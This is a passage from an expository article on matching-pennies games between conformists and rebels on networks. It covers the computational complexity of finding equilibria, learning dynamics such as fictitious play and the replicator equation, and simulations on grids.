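1. Two observers watch each other and all the original members.
2. A third observer watches only the second.
3. Three rebels form a ring in which each watches the next. One of them also watches the first and third observers.

On its own, the ring has no pure equilibrium, because three players with only two actions cannot each differ from the next. If the original members split evenly between heads and tails, the first two observers choose opposite sides. The third opposes the second, so it agrees with the first. The ring member who watches the first and third observers opposes them both, and the rest of the ring can then settle on their actions.

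If the split is uneven, one side leads by at least two, since the number of members is even. The first two observers then take the less popular side, and the third takes the more popular one. The ring member sees two observers whose choices cancel out, so the ring has no stable set of choices. The enlarged network therefore has a pure equilibrium exactly when the original network has the required split.

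The two theorems are about different games, although Kun and colleagues present this as a simpler proof of Cao and Yang's result. The observers can respond to the original members without influencing them only because the links run one way, whereas links in the conformist–rebel game run both ways. A one-way network of rebels can imitate that game, because a rebel who opposes a stand-in who opposes some player ends up matching that player. Cao and Yang's theorem therefore implies that the one-way problem is hard too. The reverse does not follow, since a hard class of problems can contain easy ones. The one-way construction has the advantage of extending to any number of actions.

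If all the players are rebels and links run both ways, a pure equilibrium is easy to find. Each switch that benefits a player adds at least one link on which neighbours differ, so players switching one at a time reach an equilibrium after at most as many switches as there are links. This equilibrium has at least half as many such links as the profile with the most, which is NP-hard to find. Kun and colleagues prove that it is also NP-hard to decide whether the rebels have a strict equilibrium, in which every player would lose by switching.

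### Why trees are easier

Pei and colleagues' algorithm for trees, which works inward from the tips of the branches, avoids this difficulty. For n players with m actions and at most Δ neighbours each, it runs in time of order n(Δ + m)m^(Δ+1), which is linear in n but exponential in Δ.

The exponential factor comes from trying every combination of the outer neighbours' actions. A player with 30 neighbours can have 29 of them further out, and if each has two actions, there are 2²⁹ (about 537 million) combinations to try.

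Two-action games are quicker to solve because a player cares only about how many neighbours show heads. Once the player's own action is fixed, the nearest player in each branch can show only heads, only tails, or either. If four of these neighbours must show heads and three can show either, the number showing heads can be anything from four to seven. Computing this range takes about as many steps as the player has neighbours, so the two-action game is easy to solve on every tree, even one with large hubs. The method works because the branches meet only at that player. In a network with many rings, the branches are also connected elsewhere, so the actions in each branch cannot be worked out separately.

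### Problems that always have a solution

A game always has an equilibrium if mixed ones count, so NP-hardness is the wrong measure for the second problem, which is to find one. Computer scientists classify such problems by the argument that guarantees a solution.

Nash proved that an equilibrium exists by using Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which states that a continuous map from a solid ball to itself leaves at least one point where it was. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou note in *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* that this makes the proof nonconstructive, meaning that it doesn't give a fast way to find the equilibrium.

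Papadimitriou introduced the class PPAD to capture problems of this kind. Its standard example is a huge collection of one-way paths that never branch or merge. The solver knows where one path starts and can compute the next and previous step from any place. The solver must find the end of any path or the start of another one. A solution must exist because the known path has to end somewhere, but that path may pass through exponentially many places first.

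PLS (polynomial local search) contains problems whose solution is a state that no single small change can improve. Each improvement raises a score that cannot rise forever, so a solution exists, but reaching it may take exponentially many improvements. CLS (continuous local search) contains exactly the problems that belong to both PPAD and PLS, according to a theorem cited in *The Complexity of Two-Team Polymatrix Games with Independent Adversaries* (Hollender, Maystre and Nagarajan, 2024).

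| Class | Why a solution exists | Typical problem |
|---|---|---|
| NP | there may be none | decide whether a conformist–rebel game has a pure equilibrium |
| PPAD | a fixed-point argument | find a mixed equilibrium of an arbitrary game |
| PLS | a score that cannot rise forever | split a network into two groups so that moving one member never raises the total weight of the links between them |
| CLS | both arguments | find a point in a box where a quadratic polynomial has no downward slope to follow |

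A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and a fast algorithm for it could be used to solve every other problem in the class quickly. In *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria in Generalized Games*, Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2025) cite evidence from cryptography that PPAD-complete problems have no fast algorithm. If certain cryptographic assumptions hold, no such algorithm can exist.

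### When tossing coins is not an equilibrium

In the conformist–rebel game, it is an equilibrium for everyone to toss a fair coin, so finding one takes no computation. This is consistent with the hardness theorems for mixed equilibria, which apply to networks whose links can have other payoffs.

Making some links worth more than others is not enough to rule out half-and-half play. If one link is worth a penny and another a thousand, a neighbour who tosses a coin still makes heads and tails equally good on both. Half-and-half play can fail when the payoffs favour one action, as when the matcher earns 3 for a match on heads. With xᵢ again running from −1 for tails to +1 for heads, player i's payoff on any two-action link with player j has the form

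αxᵢxⱼ + βxᵢ + terms that i's own choice does not affect.

The first term gives i a reason to match or differ from j. The second is a fixed bonus for one action and has the same effect as a stubborn neighbour. For the matcher who earns 3, α is 1.5 and β is 0.5. The half-and-half profile is an equilibrium exactly when each player's bonuses sum to zero across their links.

If they do not cancel, a computer has to work out which players always show heads, which always show tails and which mix. Once it has the right combination, a linear program can find the probabilities. But each player has three possibilities, so 20 players have about 3.5 billion combinations.

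### Networks with only cooperative links

Cai and Daskalakis first considered networks in which the two players on each link always receive the same payoff. A potential function guarantees a pure equilibrium, but finding one is PLS-complete. Their reduction starts from the problem of splitting a network into two groups (listed in the table under PLS), which is the same as finding a pure equilibrium among rebels whose links have different stakes.

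Unequal stakes are therefore enough to make pure equilibria hard to find. If stakes vary from one penny to 2⁵⁰ pennies, the potential can rise in tiny steps over an enormous range. Players who ignore gains smaller than ε stop much sooner, after a number of switches at most proportional to ndu/ε, where n is the number of players, d the largest number of neighbours and u the largest payoff on a link.

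A mixed equilibrium may be easier to find than a pure one. Finding a mixed equilibrium is in PPAD by Nash's theorem and in PLS because the game has a potential function, so it is in CLS. For rebels with unequal stakes and no bonuses, finding a pure equilibrium is PLS-complete, but a mixed one is trivial to find because they can all toss fair coins.

### Mixing cooperation and competition

If some links are cooperative and others are competitive, finding any equilibrium is PPAD-complete. Cai and Daskalakis prove this by splitting arbitrary payoffs into a shared part and an opposed part. If u gets x and v gets y, let

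a = (x + y)/2 and b = (x − y)/2.

Any payoffs x to player u and y to player v can be written as x = a + b and y = a − b. Both players get a from a cooperative game, and u gains b from v in a competitive one. For example, payoffs of 5 to u and 1 to v consist of 3 for each player and a transfer of 2 from v to u. Two links between the same players, one for each kind of game, could therefore reproduce any two-player game, and finding an equilibrium of a network of arbitrary games was already known to be PPAD-complete.

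A network allows only one link between two players, so Cai and Daskalakis replace each player with a pair of twins. For every link in the original network, the two first twins play the cooperative part with each other, and so do the two second twins. Each first twin plays the competitive part with the other player's second twin. If the twins in each pair always use the same probabilities, each twin earns what the original player would have earned.

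To make each pair of twins show heads equally often in every equilibrium, a third player plays what amounts to matching pennies with both of them for very high stakes. This player wants to match the first twin and differ from the second. Suppose that in some equilibrium the first twin shows heads more often than the second. The third player then always shows heads. The first twin, who wants to differ from the third player, always shows tails, and the second, who wants to match, always shows heads. This contradicts the assumption, and the opposite case fails in the same way.

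The resulting network has three groups of allies: the first twins, the second twins and the players who keep them together. Links are cooperative within a group and competitive between groups. Dividing the players into three such groups therefore does not make the problem easier.

Cai and Daskalakis also show that a network can be hard to solve even if the two players on every link have opposite interests. One player's gains may be twice the other's losses, for instance. Suppose u gets 2A and v gets −A on one link, while u gets −A and v gets 2A on another. Together, the two links give each player A, so they form a cooperative game. With twins added, a network of such links can simulate one that mixes cooperation and competition, so finding an equilibrium in these networks is PPAD-complete too.

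### From three groups to two

Conformists and rebels are two groups of allies in this sense. Let U be the number of links on which neighbours agree minus the number on which they differ. A conformist who switches to a better choice raises U and a rebel who does so lowers it, so the game is a contest between the two groups over U. Every two-group game has a number like this, although with other payoffs it may not simply count agreements.

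Each player in a network game randomises independently. If the members of each group could coordinate their random choices, the two-group game would be a two-player zero-sum game. The complexity of the two-group case stayed open for 15 years after Cai and Daskalakis settled the three-group case.

Hollender and colleagues proved that the two-group problem is CLS-hard, even if each player has only two actions and one group has no internal links. They proved this by reducing the polynomial problem in the table to it. The two-group problem is CLS-complete when one group has no internal links.

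Their theorem concerns very precise answers. An ε-equilibrium is a profile in which no player can gain more than ε by switching strategies. The theorem makes it very unlikely that any algorithm can find one in time that grows only polynomially with the number of digits of precision. For games in which one group has no internal links, Hollender and colleagues also give a simple algorithm whose running time grows with 1/ε², so each extra decimal place takes about 100 times as long.

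*The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, June 2026) proves that the general two-group problem is PPAD-complete. The problem is therefore as hard with two groups as with three, and as hard as in networks with arbitrary payoffs. The result holds even if the required precision tightens only polynomially as the game grows. If payoffs are not confined to pairwise links, the problem is PPAD-complete even with two teams of two players. If one team has only a single player, the problem is CLS-complete.

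The proof builds on a result that Bernasconi and Castiglioni published earlier in 2026, about problems where one side minimises a function and the other maximises it. It uses a circuit whose nodes can be 0, 1 or undetermined. One type of gate outputs 1 if both inputs are 0, and 0 if either input is 1. The other has two outputs. Both copy the input if it is 0 or 1, and at least one must be 0 or 1 even if the input is undetermined. Finding values that satisfy every gate is PPAD-complete. Anagnostides and colleagues designed small groups of players whose equilibrium choices imitate the gates. Each equilibrium of the whole game gives a solution either to the circuit or to a second PPAD-hard problem built into the game.

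In the first version of this game, payoffs depend on products of three players' choices, which pairwise links cannot produce. The proof rewrites these products in terms of cubic curves and approximates each curve by many tangent lines. Extra players select the right tangent, leaving only products of two choices.

This theorem covers two-group networks with arbitrary payoff tables. It does not settle the narrower case where conformists and rebels all play for equal stakes and have some stubborn neighbours. The difficulty of computing rough approximations is also partly unresolved. For arbitrary network games, Bernasconi and colleagues cite Rubinstein's theorem that finding an ε-equilibrium is PPAD-complete for some fixed ε, even when each player has two actions and at most three neighbours. Anagnostides and colleagues leave open how hard it is to reach a fixed precision in team games.

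### Algorithms on random games

*An Empirical Study on Computing Equilibria in Polymatrix Games* (Deligkas, Igwe and colleagues, 2016) tested two algorithms on networks with random payoffs. Lemke's algorithm finds an exact equilibrium by stepping between corner solutions of a system of linear conditions. The other, a descent method, repeatedly reduces the largest gain any player could make by switching strategies. Each run had a ten-minute limit.

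The networks were small, but the players had many actions. The complete networks had 26,010 payoffs, which corresponds to ten players with 17 actions each. The rings had ten players with 36 actions each. The table gives the percentage of games that Lemke's algorithm failed to solve in time.

| Cooperative links | Complete network | Ring | Grid | Star |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 2% | 3% | 0% |
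| 25% | 4% | 21% | 35% | 0% |
| 50% | 45% | 55% | 61% | 5% |
| 75% | 74% | 96% | 82% | 4% |
| All | 0% | 100% | 99% | 0% |

Mixed games were the hardest on complete networks, which agrees with the theory. On rings, however, Lemke's algorithm failed on every purely cooperative game, although these games belong to CLS and in theory should be no harder than mixed ones.

The difficulty here comes from the algorithm, because those rings are easy to solve. The profile with the highest total payoff is a pure equilibrium, and a computer can find it by fixing one player's action and working around the ring. For ten players with 36 actions each, this takes about 470,000 elementary steps, or a fraction of a second. Lemke's algorithm does not exploit the ring structure, because it treats every network as complete and fills in the missing links with zero payoffs.

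Deligkas and colleagues also tested complete networks divided into groups of allies. With 17 actions per player, Lemke's algorithm timed out on 59 percent of games with two groups and 91 percent of those with three. The two-group and three-group problems belong to the same complexity class, but the two-group games were easier to solve in this sample.

The descent method was much faster. On the games in the table, its more accurate version took between 0.6 and 3.6 seconds on average, and it never timed out. On complete networks it took about 0.75 seconds whether none or half of the links were cooperative. The most any player could still gain by changing strategy averaged about 0.001, while the theory guarantees only a bound of about 0.5.

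A profile can be far from any exact equilibrium even when no player could gain much by changing strategy. Suppose that, in the earlier path of a stubborn player on heads, a rebel and a conformist, the link between the first two is worth 1.001 pennies. If the rebel tosses a coin and the conformist shows tails, the rebel could gain only 0.001 by always showing tails. The conformist gets 0 in this profile but 1 in the only exact equilibrium.

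### Hard cases and typical cases

A hardness theorem concerns the worst case, showing that no algorithm is fast on every network unless a whole class of problems is easy. Its proof needs only specially constructed networks, such as those with twins or imitation circuits, so it does not show that most networks are hard, or that a particular network of ten players is. The experiments used random payoffs for ten players with many actions, so we can infer little from them about networks of thousands of conformists and rebels with two actions each.

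Deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists can become easier as a random network grows. Very large sparse networks with stubborn players almost always contain a blocking pair, which rules out a pure equilibrium, and a computer can find such a pair quickly by checking every link. In networks of realistic size, however, blocking pairs may be too rare for this test to help.

Hardness also limits how quickly players can reach an equilibrium by adjusting their choices over time. If a simple rule always led them to one within a polynomial number of rounds, a computer could use it to solve a PPAD-complete problem quickly. Anagnostides and colleagues see this as an explanation for an earlier finding that some natural learning rules fail to converge even when two players face two others.

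## Whether players who adjust their choices reach equilibrium

No player has a reason to leave an equilibrium, but that does not explain how players would reach one. In matching pennies, and in networks where every link is competitive, an equilibrium can be computed efficiently, yet players who adjust their choices from round to round usually do not settle at one. However, the long-run frequencies of their choices often approach an equilibrium.

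### Four switches and back to the start

Suppose two people play matching pennies repeatedly, and whoever lost the last round turns their coin over. They follow the cycle of best responses from the two-player game and return to their starting choices after four switches. Exactly one player loses each round, so the cycle is the same whether they reconsider in turn or at the same time.

Each player plays heads for two rounds and then tails for two. Each therefore plays heads and tails equally often and wins half the rounds, as in equilibrium. But the choices are completely predictable, and anyone who spotted the pattern could win every round.

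### Learning from the whole record

In fictitious play, a learning rule that George Brown introduced in 1951, each player plays the best response to the frequencies of the opponent's past choices. If both start on heads, and a player who is indifferent repeats the previous choice, play goes through runs of 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 rounds and so on. Neither player changes during a run, so the same player wins every round of it.

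After 21 rounds, the mismatcher has shown heads 15 times, or 71 percent. After 993 rounds, the more lopsided of the two players' records is 528 tails to 465 heads, or about 53 percent tails. After 9,901 rounds, the larger share in the more lopsided record is down to 51 percent.

Let A be the matcher's lead of heads over tails so far, and B the mismatcher's. In each round of a run, one lead moves a step away from zero and the other moves a step towards it, so |A| + |B| stays the same. This sum rises by 2 only when a lead passes zero, because the opponent reacts a round late. The leads therefore grow roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, and they approach zero as a share of all rounds.

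In a continuous-time version, players react at the instant a lead reaches zero. Then |A| + |B| stays constant, and the distance of the frequencies from 1/2 shrinks in proportion to 1/t. Apart from how fast they change, the frequencies follow the same equations as the shares in Matsuyama's population, which is why that population settles at half-and-half when conformists meet only rebels.

Game theorists once hoped that such frequencies would always approach an equilibrium. Berger (2006) recounts that Robinson proved this for two-player zero-sum games and Miyazawa proved it for two-player games with two actions each, before Shapley found a counterexample in which each player has three actions.

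### The replicator equation

The replicator equation comes from the study of evolution, where it describes how the share of each type in a population changes. It also describes a player who learns gradually. The probability x of an action changes at the rate

dx/dt = x × (payoff from the action − the player's average payoff).

Computer scientists use a step-by-step version called the multiplicative weights update, in which a player multiplies the weight of each action by a factor that depends on how well that action has just done.

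With p and q again the probabilities that the matcher and the mismatcher show heads, the equation gives

dp/dt = 2p(1 − p)(2q − 1) and dq/dt = −2q(1 − q)(2p − 1).

Now let H = p(1 − p)q(1 − q). Its relative rate of change is

(1/H) dH/dt = −2(2p − 1)(2q − 1) + 2(2p − 1)(2q − 1) = 0.

So H keeps its starting value forever. It is 1/16 when both players toss fair coins and 0 when either player is certain to choose one side. The curves of constant H are closed loops around the point where both play heads half the time. If the matcher starts at 80 percent heads and the mismatcher at 50 percent, H is 0.04, and both players' chances of playing heads swing between 20 and 80 percent indefinitely.

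Over a full loop, p and q nevertheless average 1/2. The matcher's log-odds of heads, ln(p/(1 − p)), change at the rate 2(2q − 1). They return to their starting value after a full loop, so 2q − 1 averages zero over the loop and q averages 1/2. The same argument, applied to the other player's log-odds, shows that p also averages 1/2.

An equilibrium of the averages is of limited use to someone playing a single round. A matcher who is playing heads with 80 percent probability is easy to beat at that moment, whatever their average over the whole loop. The closed loops also depend on continuous time. Boone and Piliouras (2019) point out in *From Darwin to Poincaré and von Neumann* that with discrete steps, H is no longer constant and play moves outwards towards definite choices. Each step follows the curve's direction for too long, so it ends slightly outside the curve. *Nash Equilibrium and Learning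 Dynamics in Three-Player Matching m-Action Games* (2024) reports that researchers have since designed algorithms whose actual play converges in games that usually produce cycles. The convergence proofs use a measure of distance to equilibrium that falls over time, whereas under the replicator equation it stays constant.

### Networks with only competitive links

A player's regret is the average payoff that the best single action would have earned, minus the average payoff the player received. A rule is no-regret if it drives regret to zero or below over time. The replicator equation does so at a rate proportional to 1/t.

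If every player on an all-competitive network uses such a rule, their frequencies approach the set of equilibria. As with play under a mediator, this happens because players without regret could not have gained by committing to a fixed action. If nobody's regret exceeds δ, the sum that the linear program minimises is at most nδ at the frequencies so far. No player could therefore gain more than nδ by departing from those frequencies.

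In *Fictitious Play in Networks*, Ewerhart and Valkanova (2019) prove a similar guarantee for fictitious play. The continuous-time version converges to the set of equilibria whenever the payoffs of the whole network add up to zero, again at a rate of 1/t whatever the size of the network. When there are many equilibria, play may approach the set without settling on one of them.

The actual play can be studied through a generalisation of H. With xᵢ again running from −1 for tails to +1 for heads, and εᵢ again +1 for conformists and −1 for rebels, the replicator equation for any conformist–rebel game is

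dxᵢ/dt = εᵢ(1 − xᵢ²) × (the sum of the neighbours' x-values).

Define D as the sum of −ln(1 − xᵢ²) over all players. D is zero when everybody tosses a fair coin, and it grows without limit as any player approaches a definite choice. Differentiating gives

dD/dt = 2 × (the total payoff of the network).

On an all-competitive network the total payoff is zero. D is therefore constant, so players can neither settle at half-and-half nor drift to definite choices. Boone and Piliouras prove the same for every zero-sum network game with an equilibrium in which every player uses every action (a fully mixed equilibrium). Their constant is a sum of Kullback–Leibler divergences, a standard measure of how much probability distributions differ, and here it equals D/2.

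They combine this with the fact that a cloud of starting points, plotted in log-odds, keeps its volume as it moves, though it may stretch and twist. The volume stays the same because the rate at which a player's log-odds change depends on the neighbours' choices and not on the player's own. Henri Poincaré showed in the nineteenth century that if a system preserves volume and its paths stay within bounds, almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point, infinitely often. Boone and Piliouras credit an earlier paper by Piliouras and Jeff Shamma with this result for networks, and extend it to networks whose members may be whole populations that also play among themselves.

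Such a return may be only approximate. If two separate pairs play matching pennies and their loops take different lengths of time, the four players together may never repeat a state exactly, though they will repeatedly come close. On the path with a rebel between two conformists, the repetition is exact. Both conformists respond to the same rebel, so the difference between their log-odds never changes. Because this difference and D are both constant, play follows a single closed curve. Around the curve, the rebel's probability of heads averages 1/2 and the conformists' averages add up to 1, as in equilibrium, but the starting point determines which equilibrium on the line the averages match.

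The volume argument applies to mixed networks too, because it does not depend on whether links are competitive. So under the replicator equation, on any network of conformists and rebels, some play that starts near half-and-half does not converge to it.

### Triangles of friends and foes

With cooperative links, the total payoff is no longer fixed at zero, so D can change. Nagarajan, Mohamed and Piliouras (2018), in *Three Body Problems in Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, studied the smallest case in which every player has two neighbours. Three players form a triangle, each player has two actions, and each link is either competitive or cooperative.

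| Links in the triangle | Play under the replicator equation | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Three competitive | closed loops if there is a fully mixed equilibrium; otherwise someone drifts towards a definite choice | proof |
| Two competitive, one cooperative | an endless cycle if the cooperative link is weak; convergence if it is strong | simulation |
| One competitive, two cooperative | closed loops, limit cycles or convergence, depending on the stakes | proof, with simulated examples |
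| Three cooperative | convergence to equilibrium, usually a pure one | proof |

A small change in payoffs can end the loops in the all-competitive triangle. In one simulation, Nagarajan and colleagues raised a single payoff on one link by a tenth. The fully mixed equilibria disappeared, and play moved to the boundary, where at least one player chooses an option with certainty.

When only one link is competitive, the outcome depends on the relative stakes. In the simulations, play circled when the competitive link was worth five times as much as each cooperative one, and converged to definite choices when all three were worth the same. Linearising the equations near half-and-half puts the dividing line where the competitive link is worth √2 (about 1.41) times as much as each cooperative one. Nagarajan and colleagues also rule out chaos in triangles with one or three competitive links by showing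 that each path stays on a two-dimensional surface, where chaotic motion is impossible.

Conformists and rebels cannot form either of these triangles, because two players who each have a cooperative link with a third must be the same type. Their triangles contain either three players of the same type, with all links cooperative, or two of one type and one of the other. When all three are the same type, the total payoff rises until play reaches an equilibrium.

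Nagarajan and colleagues have only simulations for the case of two conformists and a rebel. They set both competitive links to 1 and tried two values for the cooperative link. With the cooperative link at 0.2, the two conformists ended up moving together, and they and the rebel took turns responding to each other in an endless cycle. With it at 5, play converged.

The equation for D helps to explain both results. If c is the stakes between the two conformists, the total payoff is 2c times the product of their x-values. When they lean the same way, this total is positive and D rises, which pushes play away from half-and-half towards definite choices. What happens there depends on whether a pure equilibrium exists. If both conformists show heads and the rebel shows tails, each conformist gets c − 1, so neither wants to switch if c is above 1. If c is below 1, both would rather match the rebel,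 who then switches away again. The ordinary conformist–rebel game has c = 1, which is the boundary between these two cases.

A triangle with one conformist and two rebels also has two competitive links and one cooperative link, but here the cooperative link joins the two rebels, who want to show opposite sides. If the stakes are equal on all three links, play can stop once they do, because the conformist is then indifferent and neither rebel gains by switching.

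### Jordan's game

In the triangles above, every link affects both of its players. In J. S. Jordan's three-player matching pennies, published in 1993, the players form a ring and each cares about only one other. The first wants to match the second, the second wants to match the third, and the third wants to differ from the first. Swapping the names of heads and tails for the second player turns this into a ring of three rebels, each of whom wants to differ from the next. The only equilibrium is for all three to toss fair coins, because any bias in one player would pass around the ring and come back reversed.

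In six of the eight pure profiles, two players agree and the third differs, so exactly one player is dissatisfied. When that player switches, the next player around the ring becomes dissatisfied, and after six switches all three are back to their original choices.

Under continuous-time fictitious play, even the frequencies do not settle. A switch occurs when some player's lead of heads over tails, or of tails over heads, falls to zero. By then, the other players' leads have grown so much that each interval between switches lasts as long as the previous two combined, as in the Fibonacci sequence. The intervals soon lengthen by a factor of about 1.62 each time, so each cycle of six takes about 18 times as long as the one before. The latest cycle always lasts longer than all earlier play combined, and each player's overall share of heads keeps swinging between about 19 and 81 percent.

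In *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games*, Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026) explain that each lap of the four-step cycle in matching pennies returns all the accumulated payoffs to where they were, so laps do not lengthen and their effect on the averages fades. They also prove that a longer cycle attracts nearby play, under both fictitious play and the replicator equation, whenever no player can profit from a switch that leads off it. Their proof depends only on which action each player prefers in each situation, while earlier proofs for Jordan's game relied on particular payoffs.

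Gaunersdorfer and Hofbauer (1995), in *Fictitious play, Shapley polygons, and the replicator equation*, showed that the averages under the replicator equation approach the same polygon as the frequencies of fictitious play, instead of the equilibrium at its centre.

Players may do better by missing the equilibrium. If a win adds 1 to a player's score and a loss subtracts 1, two of the three players win at every point of the six-step cycle, so each averages 1/3 instead of the 0 they expect from tossing coins. Kleinberg, Ligett and colleagues widened this gap in *Beyond the Nash Equilibrium Barrier* by using unequal prizes. A player who mismatches gets 1 for showing heads and M for showing tails, and a player who matches gets nothing. For M = 9, the three players together expect 2.7 in equilibrium but get 10 on the six-step cycle. They prove that, for large enough M, the replicator equation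 leads to the cycle from any mixed starting point except those where all three players have the same probability of heads.

These failures occur when players treat one another's records as if they came from fixed probabilities. It is strange for players to keep assuming this as the runs grow longer. *An Experimental Study of Learning and Limited Information in Games* (Mukherji, Runkle and McCabe, 1994) compares this naive learning with a more sophisticated Bayesian kind. Theory predicts that with Bayesian learning, expectations converge to the equilibrium if everyone sees the full history of play.

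In simulations of a four-player matched-mismatched pennies game, *Poincaré-Bendixson Limit Sets in Multi-Agent Learning* (2021) found that some paths ended at the mixed equilibrium and others approached limit cycles around it. The equilibrium and the cycles each attracted play from only a narrow set of directions.

According to *Best-response dynamics in directed network games* (2021), even a small chance of one-way links, or of links on which one player benefits at the other's expense, makes a large network almost certain to contain a best-response cycle under some conditions. Many paths of play in such a network may still avoid the cycle.

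### Switching together or one at a time

The remaining results are about players who make definite choices and react only to the latest round, as in the four-step cycle. On a network, the outcome depends heavily on whether they all switch at the same time. For example, two conformists who start on opposite sides will match if only one switches, but if both switch every round, they will stay on opposite sides forever.

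In *Dynamic matching pennies on networks*, Yang and colleagues analysed the simultaneous case for conformists and rebels. In each round, everyone with a negative payoff switches and everyone else stays. The next profile depends only on the present one, and the number of profiles is finite, so play must eventually enter a cycle, which is a pure equilibrium if its length is one.

If all players are of one type, the cycle has length one or two on any network. Cao and colleagues had observed the two-step cycles in 2012 in simulations of rebels on a grid, and noted a similar theoretical result by Chris Cannings. The main idea of the proof is to follow a total that cannot fall:

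1. For each player, take the size of the majority among the neighbours, meaning the difference between the numbers on heads and on tails. Add these up over all players.
2. A player's majority is what their next choice would earn against the neighbours' present choices. It is at least what their previous choice would earn against them.
3. Every link is mutual and both players on it have the same aim. If everyone's previous choice is set against the neighbours' present ones, the payoffs therefore add up to the total from the round before. So the total never falls.
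4. Once play repeats, the total cannot rise either. Each player's next choice must then be exactly as good as the one two rounds earlier. If the number of neighbours is odd, there are no ties, and it must be the same choice.

Players with tied neighbours need an extra argument, but the result is the same. On an all-competitive network, the two players on each link have opposite aims, which reverses a sign in the third step. Players with an odd number of neighbours then do the opposite of what they did two rounds earlier, so they alternate between two rounds on heads and two on tails. Yang and colleagues prove that every cycle has length four if all links are competitive and no two players with an even number of neighbours share a link. The second condition matters because they found a cycle of length 12 in a network with just two such players linked to each other.

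With both kinds of links, the general rule for a single type fails quickly. One conformist–rebel link in an otherwise cooperative network is enough to allow a cycle of length six. For simple networks, the results are more complete:

| Network of n players | All switch at once | One switches at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Path with alternating types | cycle of length 4 | never settles |
| Ring with alternating types | length 4 or 2n; if n is a multiple of 4, length 1, 4 or n | can go on forever |
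| Path or ring with two neighbours of the same type | length 1, 2 or 4 | always settles |
| Star, most outer players unlike the centre | length 4 | never settles |
| Star, most outer players like the centre | length 1 if the centre starts satisfied, otherwise 2 | settles if the order is random |

The table's entries for simultaneous switching on alternating rings come from simulations, and the others come from proofs. The cycles in these simulations are the only ones in the table that get longer as the network grows. In a ring of six, play may take 12 rounds to repeat.

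A path of four players, with a rebel at each end and two conformists in the middle, shows the difference between the columns. If the players start with heads, heads, tails, tails, both rebels agree with their only neighbour, so both switch. The choices are now tails, heads, tails, heads. Each conformist now disagrees with both neighbours, so both conformists switch, which gives tails, tails, heads, heads. This is the starting profile with every coin turned over, so two more rounds complete a four-round cycle.

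If only one conformist had switched, the two conformists would have agreed, and each would have stayed content whatever the rebel next to it did. The rebels could then have adjusted to them, and play would have stopped. On any path or ring, once two neighbours keep each other content in this way, the other players settle outwards from them, as in the proof that a pure equilibrium exists. When everyone switches together, three players of the same type in a row are enough to guarantee that such a pair forms, unless all players are of one type and all start dissatisfied.

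The order of moves can also matter when players take turns. Consider a star with a conformist at the centre, two outer conformists who start on opposite sides, and an outer rebel. A pure equilibrium exists, with all three conformists on one side. But if only the centre and the rebel move, the outer conformists' choices cancel out, and the centre and the rebel play matching pennies forever. If the order is random and each dissatisfied player always has some chance of moving next, the outer conformists eventually get their turn, and the star settles with probability one.

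For large stars with types and first choices assigned by fair coin tosses, simultaneous switching reaches a pure equilibrium about a quarter of the time. Another quarter have a pure equilibrium but alternate forever between two profiles, and the remaining half cycle through four. If players instead switch one at a time in random order, the stars that alternated also reach equilibrium, which raises the share that settle to about half. The rest never settle because they have no pure equilibrium.

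## Computer simulations on grids and random networks

The proofs about players who react to the latest round cover networks with a single type of player, all-competitive networks and simple shapes such as rings and stars. No comparable theorem covers grids or random networks that mix conformists and rebels, and deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists is NP-hard in general. Researchers have therefore simulated play on these networks. A simulation that finds a pure equilibrium proves that the network has one, but a failed search does not prove that none exists.

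### A grid of 1,681 players

*Fashion, Cooperation, and Social Interactions* (Cao et al., PLOS ONE, January 2013) places conformists and rebels on a grid of 41 by 41 squares. Each player's neighbours are the players on the eight surrounding squares. The left edge joins the right and the top joins the bottom, so no player is at a border.

Each player is a rebel with probability r and starts with heads or tails, chosen by a fair coin toss. In every round, each player with a negative payoff switches with probability p, and everyone else stays. These players all switch at once if p is 1, while two players rarely switch in the same round if p is very small. Cao and his co-authors tried all 420 combinations of 21 values of r and 20 values of p, running each combination ten times for 500 rounds.

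They call a player satisfied if it likes the choices of at least half its neighbours, here four of the eight. A profile that satisfies everyone is a pure equilibrium. At the start, each neighbour's choice pleases a player with probability 1/2, so the chance of being satisfied is

(70 + 56 + 28 + 8 + 1)/256 = 163/256 ≈ 0.64.

By the last round, the share of satisfied players averaged 0.97 over the 420 settings. Cao and colleagues report that play reached a pure equilibrium in most settings.

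The average share of neighbours that a player likes rose less, from 0.5 to 0.73. When p was below 0.8, this share depended almost entirely on the mix of types. It was 0.96 with only conformists, 0.71 with only rebels, and lowest, at 0.68, with equal numbers of each. An even mix does worst because about half the links join a conformist to a rebel, and in such a pair exactly one player likes the other. For the overall average to reach 0.68, players of the same type must like each other in about 86 percent of their links.

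### Continents and mazes

When everyone is a conformist, the grid breaks up into large connected areas of heads and of tails, which Cao and his co-authors call continents. More than half the players end up agreeing with all eight neighbours, compared with 1 in 256 at the start. The conformists would do better still if they all chose the same side, but play stops before then. A player on a straight boundary has five neighbours that match it and three that don't, so it has no reason to switch. A player at a right-angled corner has only three that match and does switch, which wears the corner down. At a blunter corner the neighbours split four to four, and the player stays. Small areas with blunt corners can therefore survive inside a larger continent.

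Rebels instead form mazes, with narrow streets of heads running between streets of tails. A rebel on a straight street has two neighbours that make the same choice and six that make the opposite one, so it likes 75 percent of its neighbours. The average of 0.71 is slightly lower because the streets also have corners.

No arrangement of rebels on this grid can average above 75 percent. The four players in any two-by-two block are all neighbours of one another, and at most four of their six links can join players who make different choices. Adding up this limit over all the blocks, while allowing for the links that two blocks share, shows that at most three quarters of all links can join different choices. Rebels who adjust one by one, without a plan, therefore come close to the best possible result.

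When both types are present, the patterns remain clear if rebels make up less than 20 percent or more than 80 percent of the players, but they blur when the mix is close to even.

### When rebels switch together

The simulations gave poor results only when both r and p were high. In some of these settings, fewer players were satisfied at the end than at the start. Cao and his co-authors repeated the simulations for high r and p, with values of p 0.005 apart and 5,000 rounds per run. When all the players were rebels, every run reached a pure equilibrium if p was below 0.85, and none did if p was above 0.9.

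When all the rebels start on heads, every one is dissatisfied, and if p is 0.98, about 98 percent switch to tails. Those who switched are then surrounded by others who did the same, so they want to switch back. Only the 34 or so players who stayed on heads are satisfied.

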